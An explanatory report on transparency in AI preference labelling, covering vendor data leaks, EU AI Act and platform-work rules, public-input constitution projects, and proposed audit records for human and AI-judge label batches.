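In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarises what Business Insider's reporters found in 85 documents and thousands of pages. Seven confidential manuals explained weaknesses of Google's then chatbot, Bard, and how contractors should address them. The files on one xAI project contained 700 prompts for improving conversation.

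Outsiders almost never see guidelines like Bard's manual, which would help an auditor work out whether a chatbot's habits came from the annotators or from their instructions. But the same set of files included spreadsheets that listed contractors' private email addresses beside labels such as "low quality" and "cheating". One spreadsheet listed people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". Publishing the manual might embarrass Google, but a contractor named in the spreadsheets could be turned down for their next job if those were published too.

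Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files, so an auditor can't assume that their current text is what annotators followed. Scale responded by disabling all public sharing from the systems it manages and opening an investigation. This protected its workers but also removed public access to the instructions, which a company could publish without exposing anyone's address.

Mercor's breach in 2026 exposed more sensitive records. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), at least seven class actions allege that the stolen data included recorded interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims and says it follows the law. Vendors collect such records partly to prove that a human did the work, which a developer needs to know when it uses labels to check an AI judge. Keeping less of this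 evidence, and deleting screenshots once a batch passes its checks, would reduce the harm from a future breach.

Prompts need protection as well. Smith (2025) reports that contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. A developer would have to remove these details before releasing the conversations with their labels. Even then, a prompt about a rare illness in a small town can identify someone.

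### Why developers keep labels secret

Companies keep this material secret for competitive reasons as well as for privacy. After the Mercor breach, Meta paused its work with Mercor, and companies such as Meta worried mainly that rivals would learn how they train their models, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. The concern is legitimate, because a manual that lists a model's weaknesses also shows competitors what its developer plans to improve, and a good set of prompts is expensive to write.

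Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that silence also gives developers "pricing power". Workers who can't describe their experience can't use it to ask for more money elsewhere. They also can't easily share observations with people on other projects, who might have noticed the same faulty instruction. Germany's development agency, GIZ (2026), recommends transparency requirements for the supply chain and ways for workers to speak collectively.

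Most commercial objections apply to immediate publication. A developer could show current guidelines to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish them a year later, when rivals would gain less from them. It could also let annotators report faults in the guidelines to that auditor without the vendor's permission. Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding how many people labelled a dataset or how long they had for each pair.

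### What EU law requires

The lawsuits against data vendors mostly concern the treatment of workers and their data. bianet reports that Scale AI agreed to a $12.5 million settlement in April 2026 over claims that included misclassifying contractors and not paying them while they waited for tasks. None of the reported claims concerns the quality of a vendor's labels.

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. It must describe the training methods, what the model is designed to optimise for, and how the developer obtained, selected and filtered its data. For the most capable models, it must also describe adaptations "including alignment and fine-tuning". These requirements cover preference labels and AI feedback, but a developer could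 probably meet them with a general description, without including its labelling guidelines.

A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply with the Act. Its documentation form is more specific than the Act, since it covers the methods and resources used to annotate data and the models used to generate synthetic data. This information also goes to authorities on request, not to the public.

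The Act also requires a separate, public summary of training content. The official template covers every stage of training, including alignment, and has categories for user data and synthetic data. The summary mainly lists sources, so a reader might learn that a developer trained on its users' data, but not that the users' thumbs-up ratings favoured flattering answers.

Article 10 is the only one of these provisions that mentions "annotation" and "labelling". It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to manage those operations properly. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it learned from preference labels. A July 2026 law postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Article 10, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

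Member states also have until 2 December 2026 to put the EU's directive on platform work into national law. It covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, if a platform organises paid work by individuals and uses automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. An annotator in Poland who works through such a platform should therefore qualify even if the platform is American, but the directive doesn't cover annotators in Kenya, even if they work on a chatbot for Europeans. It doesn't require platforms to name their clients, but it gives workers a right to an explanation when a platform suspends their account, which many of the workers in these reports never received.

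| Rule | Human labels | Guidelines | AI feedback | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act documentation | In general terms | Not named | In general terms | Authorities, on request |
| Code of practice form | Annotation methods and resources | Not named | Models that generate data | Authorities, on request |
| Public training summary | Broad type of source | No | Broad type of source | Anyone |
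| Article 10, from December 2027 | Yes, for high-risk systems | As part of labelling practice | If the system uses it | Mainly authorities |
| Platform-work directive | No | No | No | Workers and authorities see how automated management works |

On this reading, European authorities, but not the public, can ask developers about preference labels. The authorities will learn little from a developer that never collected the details from its vendor.

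### Published principles and public input

Some developers disclose more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is free for anyone to reuse, but the company warns that the public version may omit details and that the models in use don't yet fully follow it. A label that contradicts the published text might therefore be a mistake, or it might follow an unpublished detail or an earlier version. To find out which, an auditor would need the instructions that the annotator or AI judge received.

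Dataset documentation can fill part of this gap. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), a widely used template, includes questions about who collected the data, how much they were paid and whether the raw data still exists. The last question is especially useful for preference labels because filtering can hide so much disagreement. Few developers of leading chatbots answer such questions about their own labels. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose, reported an average of about 40 out of 100 and found companies particularly opaque about training data. The overall score is a poor measure of disclosure about annotators, though, because a company can gain points for disclosing other things.

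Two exercises have invited the public to help write the principles. For Collective Constitutional AI in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements with broad support across groups of voters, and rewrote them as principles for an AI judge. They then trained one research model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The first model showed less social bias and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

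Anthropic kept its own constitution instead of replacing it with the public one. It later added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, started with people's judgments of responses instead of rules. More than 1,000 people in various countries ranked answers to contentious prompts and explained their views. OpenAI compared their rankings with what the Model Spec implied to find disagreements. It adopted some of the proposed changes and postponed or rejected others.

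Both companies kept the final decision and chose how to condense thousands of opinions into a few sentences. This is probably unavoidable, since somebody has to reconcile contradictory proposals. Publishing the rejected proposals lets others question the result, but neither exercise let participants check the labels produced afterwards. The constitution could include a disability-rights principle that the AI judge hardly ever applied, and nobody could tell without a record of its use.

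### A minimum record for one batch

A useful record lets an auditor reconstruct what the annotator or judge saw, identify who approved the rules, and trace how the original labels became the final dataset. It doesn't have to include everything a company knows. The example below is for 2,000 pairs, each labelled by three people.

| Entry | Example for human labels |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A fifth of the preference data for one reward model, with its version number |
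| Who answers for it | The developer's employee who approved the guidelines and the vendor's manager who approved the delivery |
| Firms | The vendor and every subcontractor |
| Guidelines | Version 3 for 1,200 pairs and version 4 for 800, with all the answers that managers gave to questions |
| Annotators | 40 pseudonymous IDs, with country, relevant qualifications and pay |
| Conditions | 15 minutes per pair, falling to 12 on day eight; skipping allowed; chatbots forbidden |
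| Items | The prompt, both responses, the models that wrote them and their order on screen |
| Labels | All 6,000 first choices, plus 310 later changes with the reason and the ID of whoever made each one |
| Repeats | 300 labels collected again from the same people after two weeks |
| Agreement | 71% before any discussion or filtering |
| Discards | 140 pairs, with the rule that removed them |

An auditor could use this record to check whether longer responses started winning more often when the shorter time limit took effect on day eight. If the guidelines changed on the same day, it would be hard to separate the two effects, so a developer should avoid changing both at once. The public could see the guidelines, conditions and totals. An approved auditor could also see individual labels and prompts, with personal details removed. Only the vendor would hold the list that matches IDs to names.

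An AI judge's labels depend on settings that are as easy to lose as records of human annotators' working hours and pay. This example covers 200,000 pairs.

| Entry | Example for AI labels |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The reward model that uses the labels and their share of its data |
| Who answers for it | The employee who approved the judge and its principles |
| Judge | The exact model version, its provider and whether it belongs to the same family as the chatbot |
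| Instructions | The full prompt, including any worked examples |
| Principles | All 20 principles, with the number of the one used for each label |
| Settings | The temperature, one call for each order of the responses, and the rule for combining the two |
| Items | The prompt, both responses and the models that wrote them |
| Outputs | 400,000 sets of probabilities and any written reasoning |
| Unstable pairs | 24,000 pairs where the winner changed with the order, recorded as ties |
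| Human check | 300 random pairs and 200 about health or self-harm, with agreement for each group |
| Discards | 9,000 pairs, with the rule that removed them |
| Replacement test | 200 fixed pairs for any new judge to label before it takes over |

Saving the judge's outputs matters most when another company hosts the model. If that company withdraws it, an auditor can still count from the saved outputs how many labels were close calls and see which principles the judge used for them.
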